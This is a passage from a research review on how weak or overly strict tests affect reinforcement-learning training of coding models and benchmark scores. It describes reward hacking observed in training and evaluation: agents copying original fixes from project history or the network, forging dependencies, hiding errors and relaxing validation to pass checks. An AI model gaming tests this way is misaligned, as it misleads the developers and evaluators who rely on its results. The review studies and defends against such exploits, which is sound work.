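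These judgements seem much more reliable than those in Rajan's audit, where 31 of 61 verdicts were correct. Newer models may be part of the reason. The question is also easier to answer by reading, because the judges compare a test's requirements with the description. Deciding whether a test blocks an exploit requires predicting how two pieces of code will behave together, and running them is cheaper and more accurate.

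The method flagged 23% of the full SWE-bench Verified benchmark and 35% of SWE-bench Pro. The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 relax the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified and re-ran 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% passed, enough to raise some agents' scores by 12 percentage points. SWE-ABS's stronger tests lowered scores on the same benchmark by a similar amount, 14.6 points on average, so fixing only the tests that are too strict, or only those that are too weak, could give a very misleading ranking.

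Some of the 61% may be incorrect, however. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to relax tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Some of those patches may be correct, since the judges miss some strict tests, but others probably passed because the tests had become too weak. A relaxed test therefore needs the same two-sided check as a strengthened one. It should accept a correct patch that used to fail and still reject the patches known to be wrong.

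## Training experiments: what stronger tests change in the trained model

Stricter tests can help training in two ways. They stop rewarding wrong programs, and they make easy tasks harder, so more GRPO groups contain both passing and failing attempts. Either effect could raise a benchmark score, so a higher score doesn't show that the model exploits its tests less. Most of the studies below measured only scores.

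Some teams finish strengthening the tests before training starts. Others train a model to write tests that the solver's current programs will fail. None of these experiments used verifiers from the June or October loops, so they evaluate stronger tests in general.

### New tests aimed at candidate solutions

*EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for about 22,000 programming problems from public collections. GPT-4.1 mini first rewrote each problem to make it harder and then wrote about 20 tests for it. Eight open models then each wrote eight solutions to each problem, for a total of 64 candidates per problem.

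The team added tests over three rounds, prompting a model in two ways each round. In one prompt, the team gave the model five candidates and their test results, and asked for tests covering cases the existing suite missed. Two of the five had the highest pass rates, and the other three differed most in which tests they passed. In the other prompt, the team gave it five candidates whose results on the suite were nearly identical, and asked for tests that at least one would pass and at least one would fail.

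A filter then removed every test that fewer than 10% of the candidates passed, since an expected answer that hardly any program produces is probably wrong. It kept at most five tests with the same pattern of passes and failures. It also dropped problems that had fewer than five tests left or more than 60 perfect candidates.

The 10% rule is needed because the original reference solution doesn't answer the rewritten problem, but it is a weak substitute for running a known correct solution. The filter keeps a test only if at least seven of the 64 candidates pass it. If only five handle a difficult case correctly, the filter deletes the test that would have caught the other 59. It also keeps a test with a wrong expected answer if seven candidates give that same wrong answer.

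Over the three rounds, the share of candidates that passed fell from 43.80% to 31.22%. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that this drop alone doesn't prove that the tests are better. They trained Qwen3-4B on the tests from each round and averaged its scores on several coding benchmarks.

| Training data | Problems | Tests per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 44.8 |
| First tests | 18,803 | 10.8 | 46.6 |
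| After round 1 | 20,867 | 20.9 | 47.2 |
| After round 2 | 21,412 | 28.4 | 48.5 |
| After round 3 | 21,642 | 35.0 | 49.0 |

Training with the first tests accounts for 1.8 points of the 4.2-point gain, and the later rounds for 2.4. But the later rounds also enlarged the set of training problems by 15%. Many problems that the filter had at first excluded, because nearly every candidate solved them or too few tests survived, qualified once there were more tests. Keeping the problems fixed would have isolated the effect of stronger tests. There is also only one score per round, with no indication of how much scores vary between training runs.

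The models solved more benchmark problems with each round, which is still encouraging. But Ruan and colleagues didn't count the wrong programs that earned reward during training, so harder problems may explain some or all of the rise.

*HardTests* (He and colleagues, 2025) uses a pipeline called HardTestGen. According to *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a model writes programs that generate test inputs, including some designed to make slow solutions time out, and known correct programs then validate the outputs. These correct programs are a more reliable source of expected answers than a vote among candidates. Ruan and colleagues object that methods of this kind generate many tests that catch the same mistakes, so scoring takes a lot of computation when every training attempt has to run all of them.

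### Stricter tests for repository tasks

Contest problems are short, so the results may not apply to agents that work on a whole software project. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on repository tasks, with up to 100 turns per attempt. The untrained model solved 47.4% of a 483-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. Training on R2E-Gym with its original tests raised this to 62.0%, and training on a curated set of 7,500 tasks from three collections raised it to 65.0%.

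In their conclusion, Liu and colleagues credit both curation and stronger tests for the final score. But they report in their appendix that the 65.0% run used only the 7,500 curated tasks, with their original tests, so the extra 3 points are not evidence that stronger tests help.

These results are weak evidence even for curation, because the two runs used different data and somewhat different training settings. The team also picked the sampling settings that gave each final model its best score on this benchmark. With the same sampling settings for both, the scores were 64.2% and 62.0%. On the first version of SWE-bench Pro, which the team kept as a test set, both models solved 38.3%. On the second version, the curated model did slightly worse, with 59.7% against 60.5%.

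The better evidence comes from a separate pair of runs on the same 4,889 tasks. The runs differed only in the tests that determined the reward.

To find tasks with weak tests, the team gave an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B a shell and access to each task. The agent wrote plausible but wrong patches and scored them with the same program that computes the training reward. In 5,351 of 17,861 tasks (30%), at least one wrong patch earned full reward. For example, one task was to fix a reported crash when the image library Pillow inverted a black-and-white image. The test called the function but didn't check the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed. The agent also wrote correct patches that differed from the gold patch, and rejected 17.6% of the tasks because their tests were too strict.

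The same model then strengthened the weak tests, with instructions to add only requirements that follow from the issue or from the project's established public behaviour. The gold patch had to pass each new suite, and the unrepaired code had to fail it. This produced 4,909 strengthened suites, nearly all of which were used in the paired runs.

After 200 training steps, the model trained on the stronger tests solved 59.1% of the SWE-bench Verified subset. The model trained on the original tests didn't get above 55.5% at any checkpoint up to step 350. The first model also scored higher at every step where the team compared the two.

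The difference of at least 3.6 points is larger than the differences of 1.3 and 2.2 points that Liu and colleagues describe as near the noise level in other comparisons. But it comes from one run per set of tests, and scores can change a lot within a run. For example, their main 4B run lost 8.6 points in the 200 steps after its best result. Because the lead is consistent, it is unlikely to come from one lucky checkpoint, but ruling out a lucky run would require a second pair of runs.

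The stronger tests may have helped partly because this training setup counts a task as mastered, and never shows it again, once all eight attempts at it pass. By step 250, 40.9% of tasks counted as mastered under the original tests, compared with 29.0% under the stronger ones. Weak tests can therefore remove a task before the model has learned to solve it, in addition to rewarding wrong patches. Stronger tests might help less in a training run that keeps returning to old tasks.

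Liu and colleagues treat the gap in mastery as an estimate of how much of the apparent mastery was false. That goes too far, as they partly acknowledge in their appendix, because the two models learned from different rewards and produced different patches. Some of the new tests may also reject correct work. In a separate comparison, training on curated tasks led to faster mastery than training on tasks the curation had rejected (35.3% against 23.8% by step 250), and to a higher score on SWE-bench Verified. So mastery can rise or fall when the training data improves, which makes it a poor measure of test quality.

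### Were the wrong patches blocked?

Before training, the team did not check whether the strengthened tests reject the wrong patches that had exposed the weakness, which is the second half of Rajan's criterion. About half of the tests added to R2E-Gym tasks did not fail on the unrepaired code, although such tests can still catch a patch that breaks something.

Liu and colleagues later added the missing check but ran it on only 20 tasks. One task was for doccmd, a tool that runs commands on code examples in documentation. The goal was to let it search whole directories. A wrong patch looked only for two default file types and ignored the user's settings, but earned full reward. It failed the strengthened tests, which configured another file type.

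The SWE-bench Verified score can't show how many of either model's passing patches are wrong, because that benchmark has weak tests too. The weak tests probably don't explain the lead, since a model rewarded by stricter tests should, if anything, submit fewer patches that pass only because the tests are weak.

The team did measure one exploit during training, in which the model looks into the project's later history. Many task containers include this history, and it contains the original fix. In a training run of a 9B model without protection, the share of attempts that looked there rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. The team estimates that looking there raised average reward by 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1.

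This is the clearest case here of training making a rare behaviour normal. An audit at step 10 would have found the exploit in about one attempt in 20, and a developer might have tolerated that. Stronger tests don't help against copied fixes, so the team deleted the later history and blocked network access.

The deletion can fail without stopping the run, so Liu and colleagues check each container for leftovers. In an earlier run, this check showed after 240 steps that the protection was missing.

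They also measured how much access to the history and network affects evaluation. With both open, Qwen3.8-27B solved 39 of 60 attempts at SWE-bench Pro, but 19 of those relied on a hack. With both closed, it solved 30, and the audit found no hacks.

### One training step of Code-A1

Tests written before training can't respond to mistakes that the model develops later. Code-A1 therefore trains two models together, a solver and a test writer. Both start from the same version of Qwen2.5-Coder, and each question comes with a true solution. One step works as follows:

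1. The solver writes eight candidate programs for a question.
2. The test writer reads the question and a candidate, then writes eight suites of five tests, each aimed at that candidate's likely weaknesses. It does this for every candidate.
3. The system runs each test's input through the true solution. It discards duplicates and inputs that cause an error. If the expected answer is wrong, the system replaces it with the true solution's answer and keeps the test, but the test writer gets no credit for validity.
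4. Each candidate runs on the new tests and on stored tests that earlier candidates failed.
5. The solver earns more reward for passing more tests. The test writer earns more for valid tests and for tests that the candidate fails.
6. GRPO updates both models. New tests that the candidates failed go into the store, and stored tests that they now pass are removed.

Let h be the share of stored tests that a candidate passes, n the share of new tests it passes, and v the share of the test writer's tests that are valid. For a single suite, the rewards are

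solver: (h + n)/2

test writer: v/2 + (h − n + 1)/4.

Suppose the candidate passes 80% of the stored tests and 40% of the new ones, and four of the five new tests are valid. The solver receives a reward of 0.60 and the test writer receives 0.75. If the test writer had written five easy, valid tests that the candidate passed, the solver would have received 0.90 and the test writer 0.70.

In this example, difficult tests earn only 0.05 more than easy ones because one of the difficult tests was invalid, so the test writer has a fairly weak incentive to find faults. Wang and colleagues gave validity and difficulty equal weight to keep the test writer from producing impossible or incorrect tests.

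The experiments use one model to write programs (the solver) and another to write tests, because a single model doing both could increase its reward by writing easy tests for its own programs. Earlier methods dealt with this by hiding the program from the test writer, which made the tests less specific. Here the two models have opposed rewards, so the test writer can read the code without being rewarded for helping the solver.

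The store is meant to keep the solver from repeating old mistakes. But a test leaves the store once the current candidates pass it, so a mistake that returns later will go undetected unless the test writer happens to produce a similar test. Keeping a sample of the solved tests would protect better against this.

The true solution prevents wrong expected answers from affecting the solver's reward, but it does not fully prevent invalid inputs. For example, if a problem says that a list is never empty, the true solution may still return something for an empty list, and a correct candidate that crashes on that input would lose reward. The AtCoder study avoided this by checking inputs against each problem's rules.

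Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for 111 steps on 9,688 questions. They report that Code-A1 did as well as or better than training on human-written tests, and better than training a single model in both roles. Human-written tests are the right baseline because they separate the benefit of adaptive tests from the benefit of reinforcement learning in general. The 3B test writer scored 15.29 on a measure of test generation, slightly above the 14.72 scored by a 7B model without this training.

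The solver's results are benchmark scores, so they don't show whether the two-model arrangement made the solver less likely to exploit a weak suite. In principle it might, because a program tailored to one suite is soon run against new tests, but only as long as the test writer can find the solver's mistakes.

### ATGen trains only the test writer

*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar contest to improve only the test writer. GPT-4o-mini writes the programs and is not itself trained. The system samples GPT-4o-mini's ordinary attempts at a problem until one passes the current test but fails a human-written suite. The test writer must then write a test that this program fails.

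The team decided against asking GPT-4o-mini for a wrong program that would pass the tests, because the test writer might then have learned to spot artificial faults. This choice makes sense for a tool meant to catch ordinary mistakes, but it leaves out programs written deliberately to deceive the tests. To save computation, the system normally looks for a harder program only when the test writer has caught the original one.

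ATGen protects against invalid tests more directly than Code-A1 does. Its test writer generates an input and predicts the correct output, and it earns the reward for catching a faulty program only if a known correct solution gives the same output. This check also depends on that solution behaving sensibly on every input.

ATGen's test writer, based on Qwen2.5-7B, was tested on 911 pairs of a problem and a faulty program. It produced a correct test that caught the fault in 36.99% of attempts, compared with 16.24% for UTGen, an earlier model of the same size trained on a fixed set of examples. An ATGen test still misses the fault or has a wrong answer almost two thirds of the time, so a useful suite needs many of them.

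The catch rate measures how well the tests reject wrong programs, which a solver's benchmark score doesn't. But the programs were a fixed sample with ordinary mistakes, not ones written by a model trained against ATGen's tests. Li and colleagues also report that the tests provide a better reward for training code models.

### ACE looks for crashes

In *ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026), one model alternates between solving problems and writing test inputs. It isn't asked for expected answers, because those could be wrong. A program fails a test if it crashes or doesn't finish in time, regardless of its output.

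The system keeps an input as a good example for the test writer if only some of the 16 candidate programs fail on it. If every program fails, the system discards the input because it is probably invalid. If none fails, the input becomes a bad example, so the model isn't trained to write easy tests for its own programs.

The rule lets some invalid inputs through. An illegal input that crashes three carelessly written programs but not the other 13 looks just like a useful test. ACE also discards inputs that violate the problem's specification, but only if it recognises them.

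A more serious drawback of ignoring outputs is that a program that returns 0 for every input would pass all of these tests, because it never crashes. ACE avoids training on such programs by also running the candidates on the problems' existing tests, which have correct answers. It then fine-tunes the solver on programs that do well on both sets of tests. The method therefore still depends on trusted tests, even though it doesn't need a reference program.

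The table shows the share of problems solved on the first attempt. ReasonFlux is an earlier system trained with tests that include expected answers.

| Model | MBPP | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training | 25.6% | 41.7% | 32.4% |
| ReasonFlux-Coder-4B | 33.3% | 24.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-4B with ACE | 35.8% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 24.1% | 23.2% | 30.4% |
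| ReasonFlux-Coder-7B | 29.5% | 26.4% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with ACE | 28.8% | 29.3% | 38.9% |

ACE improved both models on all three benchmarks. The 7B version scored slightly below ReasonFlux on MBPP, so Huang and colleagues' claim that ACE consistently outperforms such systems is a little too strong. The table also doesn't include a model trained on programs selected with the existing tests alone, so we can't tell how much the crash tests added.

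Fewer crashes would improve the solver, but this isn't the most important improvement for reward hacking, because most exploits described so far run without error and return what the verifier expects.

### A preregistered comparison of weak and strong tests

The best-controlled experiment, a July 2026 comparison described in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found almost no benefit from stronger tests. Its author set the main hypothesis, the margin and the number of runs before it began. The experiment used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. MBPP+, the EvalPlus project's extended version, adds about 105 tests per problem.

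One group of models earned reward for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra ones, with everything else the same. Each group consisted of five runs of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with different random seeds, trained for 400 steps on 250 problems. Both groups were then scored with the extra tests on 292 other problems.

The models trained on the extra tests had a solve rate 0.20 percentage points higher than the models trained without them (90% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74). The preregistered aim was to show that training on weak tests lowers the solve rate by less than 1.5 points, and the whole interval is below that limit. The scoring should also have slightly favoured the models trained on the extra tests, because it used the same kind of test.

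But 1.5 points is a wide margin for this experiment, because training improved both groups by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 on the HumanEval+ problems. A loss of 1.5 points would be most of that gain, and even the upper end of the interval, about 0.75 points, is roughly a third of it. The author states that the experiment couldn't reliably detect differences between about 0.2 and 1.5 points. The results therefore rule out a loss that is large by benchmark standards, but not one that is substantial relative to the training gain.

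The two sets of tests also differed less in quality than they appear to from the numbers. About 15% of the rewarded attempts in the first group failed the extra tests. The author first tried to check samples of these by hand, but 8 of 24 verdicts in one sample depended on faults in the tests, and 6 of 20 programs labelled wrong in a later sample were not wrong. The author then examined all 2,821 cases and found that 47.57% were definitely wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). Most of the others failed because of mistakes in the extra tests, illegal inputs, differences in convention or time limits.

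Only about 7% of the rewarded attempts in the first group were confirmed wrong, and the second group lost reward for a similar number of attempts that were probably acceptable. The experiment therefore compares tests that accept too much with tests that also reject too much. A better set of extra tests might have produced a larger benefit.

### Where the weak tests mattered

This average combines problems with very different results. Before training, the author sampled 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted quite well which problems would later reward such solutions (rank correlation 0.80). On training problems with a known weakness, 45.9% of the rewarded attempts failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

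A developer could use this to decide which tests to repair. The 18 worst problems accounted for about half of the rewarded attempts that failed the extra tests, although some of these problems had faulty extra tests. Attempts made during training exposed weaknesses in another 74 problems that had looked sound in the 16 samples.

If weak tests reward wrong programs on certain problems, the model may improve less on similar held-out problems. The author looked for this effect after seeing the data. On the 47 held-out problems with weak original tests, the models trained on the extra tests were 1.60 points ahead (90% interval 0.37 to 2.82), compared with 0.03 points on the other 81.

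This result is fragile. Five problems account for 60% of the difference. Correcting for the many ways the author could have chosen the subgroup gives p-values between 0.09 and 0.39, depending on the method, and this correction covers only one kind of choice. A later repeat of the experiment with two other models did not reproduce the subgroup result.

| Result | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | deepseek-coder-1.3b | Llama-3.2-1B |
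|---|---|---|---|
| Extra share of rewarded attempts that failed the extra tests, weak problems compared with others | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Share of these failures confirmed as wrong programs | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Lead from training on the extra tests, on held-out problems with weak tests | +1.60 points | −1.39 points | positive, but uncertain |

The results in the first two rows are consistent enough to show that weak tests regularly reward wrong programs. The results in the third row don't consistently show that rewarding them makes the model worse on similar problems.

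### Why wrong answers did not spread

The share of rewarded attempts that failed the extra tests stayed about the same throughout training for Qwen and Llama, and fell slightly for DeepSeek. In a preregistered follow-up that trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps with three seeds each, the share again did not grow. The DeepSeek result is fairly convincing. The Llama runs varied more, so a rise of about four points would probably have gone undetected.

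The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong answers. On the most persistent problem, all 55 confirmed wrong programs differed from one another, and a search for signs of deliberate hacking found none. This suggests that training rewarded ordinary mistakes without teaching the models a method for getting past the tests.

GRPO's reward helps explain this. A correct program and a wrong one earn the same reward if both pass the tests, so GRPO doesn't directly favour the wrong one. A behaviour spreads when attempts that include it pass more often than attempts that don't. Looking up the original fix in a project's history raises the chance of passing on many tasks, whereas overlooking a special case in a short function usually doesn't.

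Training sometimes favoured wrong programs. In about 12% of the Qwen groups where at least one attempt passed the original tests, every attempt that passed them failed the extra tests. But mistakes on unrelated problems have little in common, so there may have been no general habit for the model to learn from them.

A theoretical result that the paper attributes to Rad and colleagues fits this pattern. According to this result, training should make wrong programs less common if the verifier is more likely to accept a correct program than a wrong one. The original MBPP tests meet this condition on average. A verifier that accepts some form of tampering nearly every time may not meet it for that exploit, especially if it also rejects some honest work.

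### Short functions and long agent tasks

The MBPP result may not carry over to agents, because a model writing one short function has very little to exploit. It has no project history to search, no test files to alter and no background process to start. The models were also small and are now old, so they may have been unable to find a clever exploit even if one existed.

The two experiments that compared different tests on the same tasks also differ in how many tests were weak. In the MBPP experiment, the audit had found weak tests for 77 of the 250 training problems. In Liu and colleagues' paired runs, an agent had judged the tests for every task too loose. Repairs should therefore help more in those runs, but the larger effect could also come from the longer tasks, the rule that retires mastered tasks, or chance.

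Other evidence suggests that persistent errors can do serious damage. According to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Egashira and colleagues (2026) added systematic false accepts to arithmetic training. The results ranged from a plateau below the best achievable performance to complete collapse, depending on the pattern of errors rather than their frequency. Those errors were artificial, but an average over 250 mostly sound problems is also an artificial way to estimate what one widely usable exploit would do.

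If Liu and colleagues kept the patches from their paired runs, they could run the strengthened tests on every patch that the original tests rewarded. This would show whether the share of suspicious patches grew during training, without training another model. A manual check of a sample, like the one for MBPP, would then separate wrong patches from correct ones that the strengthened tests reject.

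## Practice at laboratories and benchmark maintainers

Developers of large models also attack and repair their training environments, and a few have described how they do it. Their reports are better evidence of what they do than of how well it works, because measuring the effect would require a training run without the repairs. Benchmark maintainers can measure more, since running a model twice on a benchmark takes much less compute than training it twice.

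### Cleaning environments before training

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes the training of two models, Pro and the smaller Flash, mainly on coding tasks. In early experiments, the models repeatedly passed code-repair tasks by finding the published fix, for example by installing a newer release of the library they were supposed to repair or by reading the original discussion of the bug.

Xiaomi first addressed this in mid-training, the phase between general pre-training and reinforcement learning. It turned the recorded cases into training examples in which the model reflects on its faulty reasoning, revises that step, and continues from the task description. The original mistake stays recognisable, so each example shows the correction as well as the right behaviour. Xiaomi says these examples improved the model's alignment, but gives no figure.

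Xiaomi then cleaned the environments. It deleted build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and caches that could reveal a fix, removed the later project history, and blocked network access. A "hack agent" attacked the cleaned environments, first with the known exploits and then by searching for new ones. It found many that Xiaomi had neither seen in training nor covered in its cleanup. After Xiaomi closed these, the agent found more, and the rounds continued until it could no longer exploit any of the environments. This attack-and-repair loop mostly repairs the environment instead of the tests, and it too stops when one attacker fails.

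Xiaomi checks the tests separately. A coding agent attempts each task four times, and an auditing agent reads the task, the tests, the reference patch and all four attempts. The auditor first works out what a correct solution requires, then judges each attempt and compares its verdict with the reward. If they disagree, the tests may have accepted a wrong solution (a false accept) or rejected a correct one (a false reject). The audit can find only errors that the four attempts expose.

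During reinforcement learning, Xiaomi regularly audits recorded attempts. For many coding tasks, a grading model also compares the attempts with one another and sets the reward to zero if it confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked or outside answer. Xiaomi reports that the share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both models.

### What a low rate of confirmed hacks leaves open

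Each training step included about 25,000 attempts, so a rate just under 2% of the whole batch would mean nearly 500 confirmed hacks per step. The figure excludes undetected hacks, which kept their reward.

The figure also doesn't measure how much hacking the cleanup prevented. The mid-training examples, the cleanup and the zeroed rewards could each have kept the rate low, and separating their effects would require runs that each leave one out. The best evidence is the unprotected run by Liu and colleagues, in which nearly every attempt ended up looking into the project's later history. It suggests that Xiaomi's cleanup probably prevented a lot of hacking, although the two teams trained different models on different tasks.

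Xiaomi tested its grading model by training Flash on coding tasks with and without it. Separate audits found that models trained without the grader increasingly hid errors, relaxed validation, and changed configuration specifically for the evaluation. Models trained with it tended to write smaller patches that kept to the request. A similar comparison could measure the effect of the cleanup by training one copy of a model on the original environments and another on the cleaned ones. This wouldn't require repeating the full runs, which cost $0.9 million for Flash and $2.6 million for Pro.

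According to *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek reported that agents in its production training looked for answers through unintended paths, and it responded by restricting access to files and networks. Reflection AI's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) describes a training run with over 100 million attempts in four weeks. At that scale, even a very rare exploit could be rewarded thousands of times if it went undetected.

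Reflection's pre-release evaluations include a reward-hacking benchmark from an outside company, Gray Swan. Such a test can show whether the finished model hacks, but not which environments encouraged hacking or what any repairs prevented.

### Most benchmark repairs do not target exploits

Zeng and colleagues write that the official Terminal Bench repository has adopted an earlier version of their loop to audit its tasks for exploits. This is their own account, and an audit alone doesn't repair the tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the different process that produced the repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1. One agent collects the task files, earlier attempts and complaints from users. A second looks for a fault and drafts a repair, and a third runs the reference solution and challenges the diagnosis. Only the human maintainers can accept the changes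 the agents propose.

The maintainers revised 28 of the 89 tasks, some of which had more than one fault. In 16, the instruction did not match the tests. Twelve depended on something that had changed since release, such as a software package or a website, and 8 had problems with their environment or resource limits. Most of the faults made correct solutions fail. After the repairs, the average pass rate on five tasks rose from 15% or less to more than 50%. A few repairs removed undeserved passes instead. In one task, a broken setup had left the tests without a correct answer to compare against, and the pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the maintainers fixed it.

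Luo and colleagues audited passing attempts from ordinary evaluation runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and found that the new version can still be exploited. They compared models on 78 tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had passed, and on 10 of these they confirmed that at least one of its passes came from an exploit.

The repair of SWE-bench Pro had similar priorities. Its maintainers repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, for a total of 480. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* classifies each by its main fault:

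| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The grading setup or environment decides the score | 228 | 19 |
| The tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 |
| The instruction reveals the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Only 34 of the 480 tasks are there because their tests check too little. The engineers discarded 33 of these and added one check to the other, rather than writing new tests. This makes it less surprising that Rajan could still exploit some of the remaining tasks.

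The new version protects against cheating mainly through changes to the shared grading system, which now applies each patch to a clean container and allows the agent to contact only the model provider. Some agents that couldn't download a dependency forged one outside their patch, so their solutions passed in the original container but failed in the clean one.

The maintainers also measured the effect of blocking the network. With access to GitHub, a frontier model had copied the reference solution on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of them, so about a third of those successes depended on the access.

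### Changing the test or the instruction

When a test requires something the instruction doesn't mention, maintainers can relax the test or add the requirement to the instruction. Terminal-Bench 2.1 more often relaxes the test, because Buchanan and colleagues argue that stating the requirement gives the agent part of the solution. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* keeps the test and edits the instruction, because a weaker test would change what the benchmark measures. It discards the task if stating the requirement would give the solution away.

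Whether to edit the instruction or relax the test depends on the purpose of the task. In training, editing the instruction seems safer because it removes the false reject without creating a new way for wrong solutions to pass. In an evaluation, the edit may reveal the insight that the task was supposed to test. Relaxing the test avoids this, but the maintainers then have to check that the test still rejects wrong solutions.

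### Confirming that a repair works

The SWE-bench Pro team had a second engineer test each revised instruction by writing a solution from it. This engineer had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. The team kept the revision only if the solution passed the hidden tests. The engineer has the same role as the fresh solver in the October loop, and a single success is equally limited evidence.

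Luo and colleagues check whether an exploit is gone by first repeating it on the repaired task and then letting agents attempt the task again. The two checks gave different results in one of their three case studies. The repair had removed the project history that contained the protected material, so repeating the old exploit failed. But the container held another readable copy of a hidden test, and one of seven new attempts found it. After the team deleted that copy, no agent reached the protected material in further attempts by two models.

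That last result does not rule out another copy. If agents had a one-in-seven chance of finding one on each attempt, eight attempts in a row would miss it 29% of the time. Luo and colleagues therefore claim only that the agents they tested found no other way in.

In one of their other two cases, the task's configuration also named the original fix, but in a field that the evaluation system never used. Deleting it there would have looked like a repair but changed nothing. In the other case, three models had downloaded a finished description of a robot from different websites instead of reconstructing it. Blocking one address wouldn't have been enough, so the team blocked all network access. Only one of nine new attempts then passed, and it did so without cheating. The task had become much harder, and that success was the only evidence that it was still solvable.

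A maintainer can also require a fault to be demonstrated in an actual run before accepting that it exists. *Veritas* (2026) describes an automated audit that counts a fault only after running a counterexample against the real verifier. The audit confirmed that 27 of 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one. Running the counterexample settles how the verifier treats it, but someone still has to judge accurately whether it solves the task.

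### Cost and coverage

Automated repair costs far less than human review. For SWE-bench Pro, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the faults that two model-based audits had flagged in 200 tasks, or about two hours per task. At an assumed $50 an hour, that is roughly $100 per flagged task, while Zeng and colleagues' repair loop costs a few dollars per task in model fees.

The two approaches don't do the same work, however.

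| Repair effort | Who looks for faults | Who confirms a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | An attacker model | A reviewing model, stored solutions and a fresh solver |
| Xiaomi | An attacker agent and an auditing agent | The attacker, in the next round |
| Buchanan and colleagues | Agents and users | An agent that runs the reference solution, then the maintainers |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | Models, then engineers | A second engineer |

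The loop searches each task for exploits and can write new tests, which the engineers did not do. But it can't change an unclear instruction, and it skips tasks that its solver can't solve. The engineers could rewrite or discard a task. They also rejected mistaken diagnoses for 45 of the 200 flagged tasks, most often because a model had wrongly claimed that the instruction revealed the solution.

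If models check every task and people check only the ones the models flag, faulty tasks can go unrepaired. On Terminal Bench, the agents' flags matched the final repairs with 57.1% precision and 71.4% recall. That works out to 35 flagged tasks, 20 of which the maintainers repaired, and 8 repaired tasks that the agents missed. The agents' true accuracy is probably lower, because they had helped to choose the repairs.

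Buchanan and colleagues also tried their process on 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from many benchmarks. Human reviewers checked all 34 and confirmed problems in 12 of the 14 tasks that the agents had flagged, but they also found faults that the agents had missed, including an incorrect reference answer. An incorrect reference is particularly harmful in automated hardening because the loop treats it as correct. Having people check a random sample of unflagged tasks would at least show how often the agents miss such faults.

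### Comparing scores across versions

Repairing a benchmark changes its scores, and not by the same amount for every agent. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions of Terminal Bench. The rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.958, but some scores changed by as much as 12 percentage points and some agents moved up or down by three places. The line that best fits the results is

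new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score.

The formula predicts that an agent that scored 60% on the old version will score about 64.5% on the new one. But Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, scored more than 7 points above the formula's prediction, and the two weakest agents scored lower than they had on the old version. The formula therefore can't replace rerunning an agent, especially when two agents have similar scores.

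Re-scoring stored submissions would take less compute than running the agents again, but it works only if the repair doesn't change the conditions the agent worked under. In 11 of the 28 revised Terminal Bench tasks, the maintainers changed only the tests or the reference solution. In the other 17, they changed the instruction, the environment or the resource limits, so an agent might have acted differently and needs to attempt the task again.

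Resource limits alone can have a large effect on scores. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex software than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard agent program, but most of that gap disappeared when both had much more time. A comparison should therefore state the time limit and the agent software as well as the benchmark version.

Leaving a flawed benchmark alone doesn't keep its scores comparable either, because newer models may exploit flaws that older ones didn't. On the original SWE-bench Pro, Luo and colleagues compared several Anthropic models on tasks that all of them had passed. The share of tasks with a confirmed exploit rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5. Any score improvement between these two models could therefore come partly from more exploitation.

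The next model, Claude Fable 5.1, had an exploit rate of only 11%. It passed 13 fewer tasks in the comparison than Fable 5, which had used exploits on 12 of those. A reader who saw only the scores would have thought the newer model was worse at programming.

The cause of the drop is unclear. Better training environments could have produced it, but the runs also differed in whether agents could reach the project history and the network. Luo and colleagues therefore don't credit the drop to better alignment. Testing both models again with the same access would remove that uncertainty, though it wouldn't show which change in training was responsible.

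Buchanan and colleagues and the SWE-bench Pro team both recommend numbered versions. Buchanan and colleagues also want each release to identify the exact version of every task and include a public record of changes. SWE-bench Pro increasingly needs this because it now exists as the original 731 tasks, the 642 tasks of version 2, and a separately repaired "Verified" edition. *One to More, More to One* (2026) uses another selection, which leaves out 113 tasks with known faults. The study uses the same tasks throughout, so scores for its training checkpoints can be compared with one another, but not with scores on the other versions.
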